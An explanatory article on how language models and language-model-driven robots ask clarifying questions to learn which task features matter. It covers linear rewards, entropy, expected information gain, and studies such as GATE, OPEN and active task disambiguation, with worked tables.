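# How language models ask clarifying questions to learn which features a task depends on

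## Why a system may not know which features matter

A clarifying question is one that a computer system asks a person before acting, to find out what the person wants. Language models can write such questions, and so can robots whose planning software runs on a language model. The questions are needed because people who request or demonstrate a task leave much unsaid, including which features of the situation should guide the system.

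*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by demonstrating the movement several times. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the arm passes a laptop on the table at a different distance each time. When the robot later carries the coffee on its own, it keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person did care about the laptop, but it is hard to control tilt, collisions and distance all at once. The demonstrations look much as they would if the person hadn't cared, so the robot cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or occupied with the other features.

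### Features, weights and the reward

A feature is a property of a situation or option that may matter to the task, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. A weight is a number for how much, and in which direction, that feature counts for a given user. Much of the work on robot learning combines the two in a linear reward:

R = θ·φ

Here φ is the list of feature values for a path, θ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. The robot takes the path with the highest R. Learning from demonstrations works backwards from the paths a person chose to the weights that would explain those choices.

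Features make the problem small enough to learn from a handful of demonstrations. In the simulated version of the coffee task that Merker and colleagues use, a path has 21 points with 109 numbers each, or roughly 2,300 numbers in total. Four features (distance to the laptop, distance to the human, height above the table, and uprightness of the cup) reduce these to four numbers.

Quite different weights can explain the same behaviour. In an invented example, the two features are an uprightness score out of ten and the distance from the laptop in tens of centimetres. User A cares only about uprightness and has weights (1, 0), while User B also cares about the laptop and has weights (1, 1).

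| Room | Path | Upright | Distance | R for user A | R for user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | chosen | 9 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Demonstration 1 | rejected | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Demonstration 2 | chosen | 9 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Demonstration 2 | rejected | 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| New room | direct | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| New room | detour | 7 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

In both demonstrations, the chosen path scores three points higher than the rejected one, whichever user is teaching. The usual statistical model assumes that people pick a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so they mostly choose well but sometimes make mistakes. Under that model, either user would make each choice shown about 95% of the time. The demonstrations therefore fit A and B equally well, and a hundred more of the same kind would too, because the two available paths never differ in their distance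 from the laptop. In the new room the paths do differ in that distance, so A wants the direct path and B wants the detour.

That is a failure of coverage, because the feature made no difference in any of the rooms. Inattention, as in the coffee story, is arguably worse. Standard methods assume that the demonstrator attended to every feature, so when the distance to the laptop varies, they infer that it has a low weight instead of treating the weight as uncertain. Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when the demonstrations reveal little about its role, for either reason, and their method treats wide variation as a cue to ask.

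All of this assumes that the laptop is on the robot's list of candidate features, the properties it considers possibly relevant, but it may not be. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a learner has to determine which features are relevant before it can work out how to use them, and that people find it hard to write down the full list in advance. Learning from the raw numbers without a list doesn't easily solve the problem, because a flexible model with few demonstrations tends to rely on incidental details of the scene, such as the distance to an apple. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, describes three ways a list can be wrong: it can lack a feature that matters, include one that doesn't, or hold a feature at the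 wrong level of generality, such as "distance to the laptop" when the user means all electronics.

### Task ambiguity, and two neighbouring problems

The same difficulty arises outside robotics. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The reader might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a few sample articles would not show whether they also welcome tennis-themed satire. This is an example of task ambiguity, in which several different tasks fit everything the user has said or shown.

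*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) presents a test with precisely controlled ambiguity. Each sentence has two features that could decide its label. Suppose a learner sees "The researcher is in the museum" with the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" with the label Y. X may stand for a human subject or for an indoor location, so a sentence about a researcher in a meadow would be labeled X under the first reading and Y under the second. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When it did, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's best model of the time came close to them.

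Most of the models in that experiment did badly even with the category named, but they are four years old, so their scores matter little now. The 50% score is less dated, because two examples that fit two explanations don't contain the answer. A more capable model can only guess better, by sharing the user's sense of what stands out. People evidently do share such a sense, since the human participants scored 100% without being told what to look for when the deciding feature was negation ("may" against "may not"). More examples also help if some of them show one feature without the other. With up to twenty examples, the best models overtook the human participants, but all the models and people stayed well below an ideal learner, which answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out one of the explanations.

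Not knowing which features matter is different from not knowing how much they matter, though the two are easy to confuse. In the invented room above, let w be the weight on distance from the laptop. The direct path scores 9 + w and the detour scores 7 + 6w, so the detour wins only when w is above 0.4. A user with a weight of 0.3 cares about the laptop and would truthfully say so if asked, but still wants the direct path. Learning that a feature matters may therefore not be enough to choose a path.

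A system may also not know which object or value the user's words refer to. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish this problem from task ambiguity with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clearly to say whose phone it is, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to do it. Robots often face this problem. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) propose a system that asks about the visible attributes of similar objects in a scene until only one candidate remains. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) makes a related distinction between doubt about which object an instruction means and doubt about the action, as when "deal with the cup" could mean standing it upright, moving it or throwing it away. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) separates descriptions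 that fit several objects from questions that depend on personal taste.

Many systems do not distinguish uncertainty about which features matter from the other two kinds, and there is a case for not doing so. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) has a language model list possible next steps, and the robot asks a person whenever more than one step remains plausible. It uses the same method for unclear locations, numbers and objects and for unknown preferences. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the robot asks which one. The answer lets the robot act without working out why it was unsure, but it doesn't give the reason for the choice. The person may have said "the plastic one" because of the bowl's material, its size or the owner's affection for it, so the robot may have to ask again tomorrow when the bowls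 are different. A planner that already took material into account when using microwaves might not have needed to ask.

Sometimes the detail missing from an instruction also determines which feature matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says only "Stay away" while a robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction doesn't say what to stay away from. If the robot's features are distances to objects, identifying the object also identifies the feature.

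### Measuring uncertainty

To compare questions, a system needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits because its outcome is certain.

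In Hwang and colleagues' mug task, a simulated user may want more of each of five features, want less of it, or not care. This yields 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who cares about nothing. If all are equally likely, the robot starts with about 7.9 bits of uncertainty. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 128 possibilities, so even perfectly chosen questions would sometimes have to run to eight. There would be more possibilities if the task had more features or if the weights varied in size as well as direction. This is why researchers are interested in expected information gain, the average drop in entropy a system predicts from asking a given question.

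### From labels to free-form questions

Machine learning programs asked people questions long before language models could hold a conversation. In the common form of active learning that Li and colleagues describe, the user assembles a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. The program then repeatedly selects the example whose label would be most informative, and the user labels it. This saves labelling effort, but every question has the same form ("what is this one?") and can only concern something already in the pool. In *Asking useful questions*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis noted that much of the research in both psychology and machine learning had been limited to this type, and suspected that people often prefer richer questions, such as whether a feature is relevant.

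Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, had already studied how people ask questions. They distinguished label queries (the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right), demonstration queries (the robot sets up a situation and asks to be shown what to do) and feature queries (the robot asks about some aspect of the task in general). The idea of feature queries came from document sorting, where asking a person whether a word strongly indicates a category can save them from reading many documents.

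In the first experiment, 12 people watched two recorded demonstrations of each of four abstract tasks, one of which stood in for making a sandwich. They could ask whatever they liked before trying the task themselves. Each person asked about 41 questions, though only three per task were required. Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. A typical feature query was "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" The feature queries were split fairly evenly between asking whether a feature mattered, whether it had to have a certain value, and whether it could have a certain value. Only a tenth were open questions such as "how far do I lower it?"

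A second experiment reversed the roles, with 18 people teaching a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. Thirteen of them judged the feature queries the smartest. Answering one took 7.2 seconds on average, against 3.3 for a label query and 24.1 for a demonstration query. The feature average falls to 4.1 seconds without the few participants who needed the question repeated. So people prefer to ask about features, and can answer such questions quickly once they understand them. But the researchers had written Simon's questions in advance. They also tied each type of question to a single skill, which makes the comparison rough. They concluded that feature queries are the hardest type to generate automatically in a form people can interpret, since a robot's internal features may be joint angles and coordinates with no everyday name. In *An HRI Approach to Feature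 Selection*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz explored a way around this by having users pick out the important features themselves.

Language models largely removed the difficulty of wording questions. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the domain and the conversation so far, and prompted it to write the next question. This method needed no pool, and engineers didn't have to write the questions or list the features beforehand. But a model that can ask about anything can also ask about unimportant things, or ask a question when it should proceed with the task.

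The coffee robot has to make several separate decisions. It has to identify what might matter, so the laptop must already be among its candidate features. It has to decide whether to ask at all, since the user may be busy and the laptop may be at the far end of the table. If it does ask, it must choose between the laptop and the other features it is unsure of, and it can ask directly about importance, offer two contrasting paths to pick from, or request another demonstration. Then it has to turn the answer into a weight. If the user says "Yes, mind the laptop" in the room with the detour, the robot still has to determine whether that weight is above 0.4.

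## Prompting a language model to interview the user

Li and colleagues tried a method with GPT-4 called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Elicitation means drawing out a person's preferences or requirements through interaction. The method is "active" because the model chooses what to ask, and "generative" because it writes the questions itself. It needs only two prompts, one for asking the user questions and one for predicting what the user would decide.

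### Four ways to specify a task

Li and colleagues classify methods of telling a system about a task by two criteria. The first is whether the user supplies examples or free text. The second is whether the method is passive, so the user provides everything at once, or interactive, so each question can depend on earlier answers.

| | Examples | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Prompting: the user writes a description |
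| Interactive | Active learning: the program picks which example the user labels next | GATE: the model writes questions and the user replies in words |

A user can state a rule such as "no finance articles" in a few words of free text, but would have to label many articles to convey the same rule by example. Both methods are passive, so the user still has to think of everything that matters, including the awkward cases. Active learning takes over only part of that work.

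A good specification costs the user little and lets the system predict the user's judgements well. Li and colleagues write this as a quantity to minimise:

E[ α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s)) ]

Here f stands for the user's real judgements, s for the specification (in GATE, the interview transcript), and f̂(s) for the predictions a model makes after reading it. C is the cost to the user, for example in words typed. A is the average gap between the predictions and the judgements, and E takes the average over users and interviews. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. (The 2023 version of the paper called A a measure of alignment, which would have made the formula reward disagreement. The 2025 version corrects this.)

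As an invented example, suppose a five-minute interview cuts the gap from 0.40 to 0.30. It is worth doing only if 0.10β exceeds 5α, meaning the user would give up more than half a minute to remove each percentage point of error. The interview is probably worthwhile for a news feed the user reads every day, but not for a single search.

Li and colleagues fixed the user's time at five minutes and compared how well different methods predicted the user's judgements, rather than optimising this formula directly.

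### The interview and the prediction

The loop has four steps:

1. The model receives a description of the domain, such as learning which topics a user likes to read about online, along with the transcript so far.
2. The prompt tells it to write the most informative question it can about something the transcript doesn't already cover. The question should be short and free of jargon. For news articles, the prompt adds that the model should "go for breadth rather than depth" and should not assume that any answer is complete.
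3. The user answers in their own words and at any length. The question and answer join the transcript, and the model asks again.
4. When the time is up, the second prompt gives the model the transcript and one new case. The model replies with a probability between 0 and 1 that the user would say yes to it.

The loop uses the transcript in place of the weights θ in a linear reward. The model works out which properties matter for each new case, so there is no list of features and no way to look up how much weight it gives each one. The prompt tells the model to ask an informative question, but nothing in the loop calculates how informative a question will be.

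In early trials the researchers let users converse freely with the model. It repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. They then restricted each interview to one of three question forms, illustrated here with shortened versions of real questions:

| Question form | News articles | Stealing a loaf of bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
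| Generated edge case | Would you read "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"? | Is it ethical to take it from a large company, to feed your family? | Should this address, with a plus sign in the name, be accepted? |
| Yes-or-no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | Is it ethical if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed? | Do you want a length limit? |
| Open-ended | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | How does extreme hunger affect the ethics of it? | Which special characters should be allowed, and where? |

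An edge case gives the user something concrete to judge, perhaps a situation they had never considered. A yes-or-no question can be about a general preference and is still easy to answer. Open-ended questions can bring out the most information, but they may be too broad or too hard to answer.

Users who reply in free text can supply features that the model's question left out. One participant, asked about stealing from the large company, replied that stealing to feed one's family was probably fine but that stealing to get back at the company would be a problem. The model had specified the victim's size and the thief's need, and the participant added the thief's motive. Another participant objected to stealing from the closed shop because a thief would damage it, although the question hadn't mentioned damage. Neither feature would have been recorded if the participants could only click "yes"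 or "no".

### The experiment

Li and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan beforehand. They recruited 388 English speakers in the United States, mostly through the survey platform Prolific, with some computer science students added for the email task. Each person used one method in one domain for up to five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions.

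The three domains posed different difficulties. With news articles, people have to weigh topic, style and length against each other. With the stolen loaf, they may struggle even to name the features that guide their judgement. The email task was about what people believe a valid address looks like, and most of them have never read the many technical rules on the subject. People's answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77 to 23. A model that ignored these individual differences would often be wrong.

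In every domain, one group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of being interviewed. The news domain had two more comparison groups, because a collection of 160,000 real articles was available. One group labelled articles drawn at random from the collection. The other labelled examples that a program chose by sorting the articles into 15 clusters by similarity and taking some from each cluster in turn. This is a simple form of active learning.

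The main measure is p(correct), the probability the model assigns to the answer the user actually chose. If the model puts the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no. The researchers recomputed this score after each minute of the interview, plotted the improvement over a model that had been told nothing about the user, and took the area under the curve. The area is larger when the improvement comes sooner. For two five-minute interviews that both end with a gain of 0.10, the area is 0.45 if the gain rises steadily over the first minute and then holds, but 0.25 if it rises steadily over all five. The researchers excluded the time people spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond.

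They chose probabilities because, in a pilot, GPT-4 tended to give the same yes-or-no answer for a whole test set. But p(correct) depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that favors the right answer in 70% of cases scores 0.54 if it always answers 0.6 or 0.4, and 0.66 if it always answers 0.9 or 0.1, even though it gets no more cases right. An interview could therefore appear to succeed just by making the model more confident.

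### Results by domain and question form

| | News articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 16 | 28 | 54 |
| People per method | 30–31 | 30–31 | 19–26 |
| Against no information about the user | All three question forms significantly better | All three significantly better | All three better, but only edge cases significantly |
| Against the other methods | Open-ended questions significantly better than written prompts, random labels and active learning | Open-ended questions about level with written prompts | Open-ended questions significantly better than written prompts |

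The news result is the strongest, because the interviews beat three different alternatives. The email result is weaker than it looks, because people's written descriptions of a valid address made the model slightly worse at predicting their judgements than it was with no description. Open-ended questions could therefore beat the written descriptions without being significantly better than giving the model no information.

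A written prompt can make a model less accurate. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. They presumably hadn't thought of university addresses until they saw one. A model that takes the rule literally will reject the .edu address, whereas a model with no instructions would probably accept it. An interviewer might have caught the problem by showing the participant a .edu address as an edge case.

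In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that GATE beat written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the area under the curve. (Three question forms in three domains would make nine comparisons, so it isn't clear where the tenth comes from.) Six wins out of ten is about what chance would produce, and the size of the differences in the news and email domains is better evidence for GATE. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in all three domains, though not significantly in the one about stealing a loaf of bread. The 2025 version emphasizes open-ended questions more. With groups this small, the experiment is weak evidence about which form of question is best.

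The advantage was also clearer in the area under the curve than in the final score, because interviews brought the model close to its best performance sooner and further questions then added little. Li and colleagues suggest that continuing past that point may not be worth the user's time.

As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score for how reliably the model rates the cases a user accepts above the ones the user rejects. Making every prediction more confident doesn't change this score. The general pattern held, but the gains shrank, especially for open-ended questions, and the results varied more from person to person. They attribute this to GPT-4's unreliable probabilities. Another possible reason is that some of the original gain came from more confident predictions.

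### Effort

Participants rated how mentally demanding the process was on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, particularly when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. Each participant used only one method, so the comparison is between ratings from different people.

The people who wrote descriptions also overestimated how complete these were. On the news task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. On the stolen-loaf task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. These drops are better evidence than the effort ratings for the idea behind GATE, which is that people leave things out and don't notice until a concrete case reminds them. Participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations new to them, more so on the loaf and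 email address tasks than on news.

### What the design cannot show

With 19 to 31 people per group, the experiment could miss moderate differences between methods. The test sets were also small, so a single news article made up 6% of a person's score. The researchers kept the sets short so that everyone could judge every case, and they wrote the bread and email cases themselves. The five-minute sessions also don't show how people would respond to a longer interview, or whether their answers would hold a week later.

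Participants could look back at their interview while judging the test cases. The instructions told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said earlier, but the researchers couldn't verify that they did. Anyone who tried to match their earlier answers instead would have made the interview look more predictive than it was. People who were interviewed gave much the same spread of judgements as people who wrote prompts, so there was no sign that the questions had shifted preferences.

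The biggest gap in the evaluation is that no group answered a fixed questionnaire, with the same sensible questions in the same order. GATE did well against descriptions, random labels and active learning, but the benefit might come from adapting to each answer or simply from asking good questions. If good questions are enough, someone could write the list once and reuse it for every user, which would take much less work.

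### Other models and new uses

For the 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues repeated part of the news experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight model that was among the best of its kind in early 2024. It did about as well at both asking and predicting as GPT-4, which is now several generations old. But it tended to keep asking about the first interest a user mentioned, despite the instruction to go for breadth. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction and then got more than ten questions about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience in emergencies.

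They also gave the original transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and had it make the predictions. Open-ended questions still beat every alternative for news, but the email results got worse. In one interview, the model had asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and the user had said no. The user later accepted an address that did contain one, which GPT-4 had predicted correctly, while GPT-4o predicted a rejection. Li and colleagues treat the user's answer as noise, but "no" could also mean that the period is optional, because asking whether an address "should" contain one doesn't distinguish between requiring it and allowing it. In that case, the user was consistent and GPT-4o misinterpreted the answer.

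Two later papers, *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) and *TO-GATE* (2025), train the questioner instead of only prompting it. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) applies interviewing to auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. Ten goods can form 1,023 bundles, too many for a bidder to price one by one, so a language model questions the bidder, estimates the missing prices and bids on their behalf. The best version came close to the ideal allocation with up to five times fewer queries than a classical algorithm.

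Huang and colleagues simulated all their bidders with language models that answered according to a short description of a person's tastes, so their results are weak evidence about real bidders. Li and colleagues had also tried simulated users, and found that the results predicted which methods would work for real people with news and email, but not with the moral questions.

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview 30 people in their twenties about their taste in images. The model then used each transcript to propose features, which were short descriptions of things an image might show, instead of predicting directly from the transcript. A second model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a statistical model learned from the person's own ratings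 how much each feature counted. Because the features are written down, people can inspect them, which GATE doesn't offer.

The gain in accuracy was small. The system's average error on a scale from 1 to 5 was 0.549, compared with 0.561 for a conventional image model trained on the same person's ratings, a 2.3% improvement (p = 0.033). The improvement was largest for the photographs people liked most. The system also learned from 255 images that each participant had rated, so the interview supplemented a large set of labels.

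### Adaptive and fixed questions

Two studies from 2026 include the comparison that the GATE experiment lacked. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) questioned homeowners about buying windows and doors. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 of them and chose its follow-up questions based on their replies. Another 154 answered fixed questions on the same topics, and professional interviewers spoke to 24 more. The sessions lasted about half an hour.

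People said an average of 952 words to the adaptive interviewer, compared with 609 in response to the fixed questions. They also mentioned more of what the researchers call customer needs, such as lower energy bills or confidence in the installer. With a budget of about $5,000 per group, the researchers found 238 different needs through the adaptive interviews, 188 through the fixed questions and 109 through the human interviewers.

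The researchers then had a language model read each transcript and predict how that person would react to real advertisements. Accuracy on the ratings was 0.743 with adaptive interviews and 0.742 with fixed questions, so the extra material made almost no difference. Predictions from demographic information alone reached about 0.73, so half an hour of either kind of interview added very little. Customer needs are similar to the features a task depends on. The adaptive interviews were better at finding features that matter to somebody, but no better at determining how a particular person would weigh them.

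In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) got an even more negative result. A DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten open questions on subjects such as fears, values and relationships, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. GPT-5 then predicted each person's choices in 25 everyday dilemmas. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, predictions were as accurate with the fixed questions as with the adaptive ones, within the study's margin of error of about four points.

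To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, review 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives, so GPT-5 had seldom overlooked a clue. People had described themselves in general terms that were relevant to a dilemma but didn't settle it. The participants were also hard for any method to predict, because they took the same side only a third of the time when two questions posed the same trade-off in different words.

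This doesn't refute GATE, because the DeepSeek interviewer wasn't told which decisions it was preparing for. Li and colleagues' prompt named the task, so GPT-4 could ask about stolen bread when the test would be about stolen bread. Su and colleagues therefore recommend short scenarios that force the same kind of trade-off as the later decisions. Their fixed follow-ups had already asked about real compromises and broken rules and hadn't helped, so they think the scenarios must be even closer to the decisions. Deng and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their model predicted a person's ratings of one commercial better when it was also given that person's reactions to the other.

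## Choosing the most informative question

In GATE, GPT-4 judges which question is most informative, but a program can calculate this instead. The program estimates how much the answer to each possible question would narrow down what the user wants, then asks the question with the highest estimate.

### Why a prompted question may be a poor one

Suppose a user requests a program that removes all elements that occur more than once from a list. Given the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the program might return 4, 3, 5, keeping one copy of each number, or it might return only 3. To choose a question that distinguishes these readings, a model would have to compare the programs that fit the request and find where their outputs differ. A model that is only prompted to ask a question writes one without generating any programs. It may ask whether the list can contain negative numbers, which doesn't help if both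 versions of the program treat them the same way.

The list example comes from Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They hypothesise that language models are worse at this kind of survey than at writing solutions, perhaps because their training text contains few clarifying questions.

Models also lose track of what the user has already said. In a guessing game described in *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini had learned that the mystery person was male and had links to civil rights, but its list of 15 candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. A question that separates those two from the men on the list would waste a turn.

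### Expected information gain

Let θ stand for whatever the system is trying to learn, which may be a set of weights, a program or the name of an animal. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ, called the prior. After it asks question q and hears answer y, it revises these probabilities into the posterior. The information gain is the drop in entropy from one to the other. Since the system must choose q before it hears y, it averages over the possible answers:

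EIG(q) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | q) · H[p(θ | y, q)]

The expected information gain is the prior entropy minus the expected posterior entropy. Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 to compare experiments, and statisticians call the field that uses it Bayesian experimental design.

Take eight equally likely interpretations of a request, which amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, and a user who always answers correctly.

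| How the answers divide the eight | Chance of each answer | Entropy left after each answer | Average left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 and 7 | 1/8, 7/8 | 0, 2.81 | 2.46 | 0.54 bits |
| 0 and 8 | 0, 1 | none, 3 | 3 | 0 bits |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 1/4 each | 1 each | 1 | 2 bits |

The one-seven question identifies the right interpretation one time in eight, but otherwise it rules out only one. Three even splits always find the right interpretation, whereas naming them one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average. The question in the last row has four possible answers and provides twice as much information as any yes-or-no question can. A question that listed all eight interpretations would provide the full 3 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the user would then have to examine every item, so they prefer questions with few answers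 that divide the possibilities evenly.

The same quantity can take another form:

EIG(q) = H[p(y | q)] − Σ p(θ) · H[p(y | θ, q)]

A question's expected information gain is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the system already knew what the user wanted. With a perfectly reliable user, the second term is zero. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits, and a question that splits the possibilities four-four gains only 0.53 bits. That is slightly less than a one-seven split gains from a reliable answer, so an even split is worth much less if people find the question hard to answer.

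### OPEN: a prior over ten features

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that divides the work. GPT-4 handles the language, and a conventional statistical program keeps track of the weights and chooses the questions. For a reader of news articles, it works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the domain and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science.
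2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets the prior. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero, and the program multiplies its spread by 1.2 − 0.12i, where i is the feature's rank. (The count has to start at zero, or the tenth feature would have no spread and its weight could never move.) A high rank doesn't mean that the user likes the feature, only that users probably differ more over it. The program then draws many random sets of weights from the prior, each of which describes one possible user.
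3. The program considers every choice between two options that have two features each. Ten features make 45 such options and 990 different pairs. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts the pair into words and writes an example article for each option.
5. The user picks an option, and the program updates its sets of weights.
6. To predict whether the user would prefer one real article to another, GPT-4 reads off the features of both, and the program calculates the rest.

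The update needs a rule for how people choose. OPEN uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If each option's score is its linear reward, then

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the two-option case of the exponential rule that robots use to learn from demonstrations. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

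The program updates the distribution with a particle filter, which represents it by a collection of samples. In an invented example with three samples, each a set of weights, the program first assigns them equal probability. The user then picks option A, an in-depth science article, over option B, a humorous celebrity article.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on science | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
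| Weight on depth | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight on celebrity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on humour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of A | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score of B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of picking A | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Probability before the answer | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability after the answer | 0.534 | 0.303 | 0.163 |

The last row is each candidate's chance of picking A divided by the total of those chances, 1.650. The average weight on science rises from 0.83 to 1.03 and the weight on depth from 0.33 to 0.60, while the weight on celebrity falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The weight on humour would stay at 0.5 whatever the answer, because all three candidates agree about it. OPEN then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted candidates and draws new ones from it. Without that step, one candidate would eventually have nearly all the probability.

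Before the user answered, the program would have calculated a 55% chance of A, making the answer almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. But the question's expected information gain was only 0.20 bits, because much of that unpredictability comes from the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that people sometimes pick the option they like less.

In a user study on news articles, the pairs OPEN chose led to better predictions than pairs GPT-4 wrote unaided. However, the program can only ask about the ten features on the list, and it never revises the list during the conversation.

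### Active task disambiguation: sampling solutions

Ten weights can't describe every program that a user might have in mind. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore do without features and have the language model produce complete solutions:

1. The model writes a set of different solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For every solution, the system works out what the answer to each question would be if that solution were the right one.
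4. It scores each question by the entropy of those answers.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, adds the user's answer to the requirements, and starts again with new solutions.

Suppose the model writes twenty programs for the list request. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], twelve return [3] and eight return [4, 3, 5]. Asking the user what the program should return for that list scores 0.97 bits. Asking about [1, 2, 3] scores 0 bits, because all twenty programs return it unchanged. The model doesn't have to reason about which question is informative, because the scores come from the disagreement among its programs.

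The score counts every solution equally, even if the model rates some much more likely than others. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that the solutions a model rates most likely may reflect what people want on average rather than what this user wants. When all solutions count equally, the best question is always the one that divides them most evenly.

They tested this on a shortened game of 20 Questions, in which the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. At each turn, the system sampled 20 animals and five questions. The model then ranked ten guesses, and the list scored 10 if the right animal was at the top and 0 if it was missing. The scores below are averages over five games for each of 15 animals.

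| Questioner | One prompted question | Model picks from its own five | Even split | Split weighted by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The even split performed best each time, but GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well when it picked the best of its own five questions. The last column supports ignoring the model's probabilities, because using them gave worse results than calculating nothing for two of the three models.

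The second experiment used programming problems from two collections, HumanEval (short exercises) and APPS (harder, competition-style problems). The system asked four questions about each problem. For a yes-or-no question, it gave an input and a proposed output and asked whether the output was right. For an open question, it gave only an input and asked for the output. The numbers are the percentages of generated programs that passed hidden tests.

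| Problems and model | Before asking | Yes-or-no, prompted | Yes-or-no, even split | Open, prompted | Open, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 46 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
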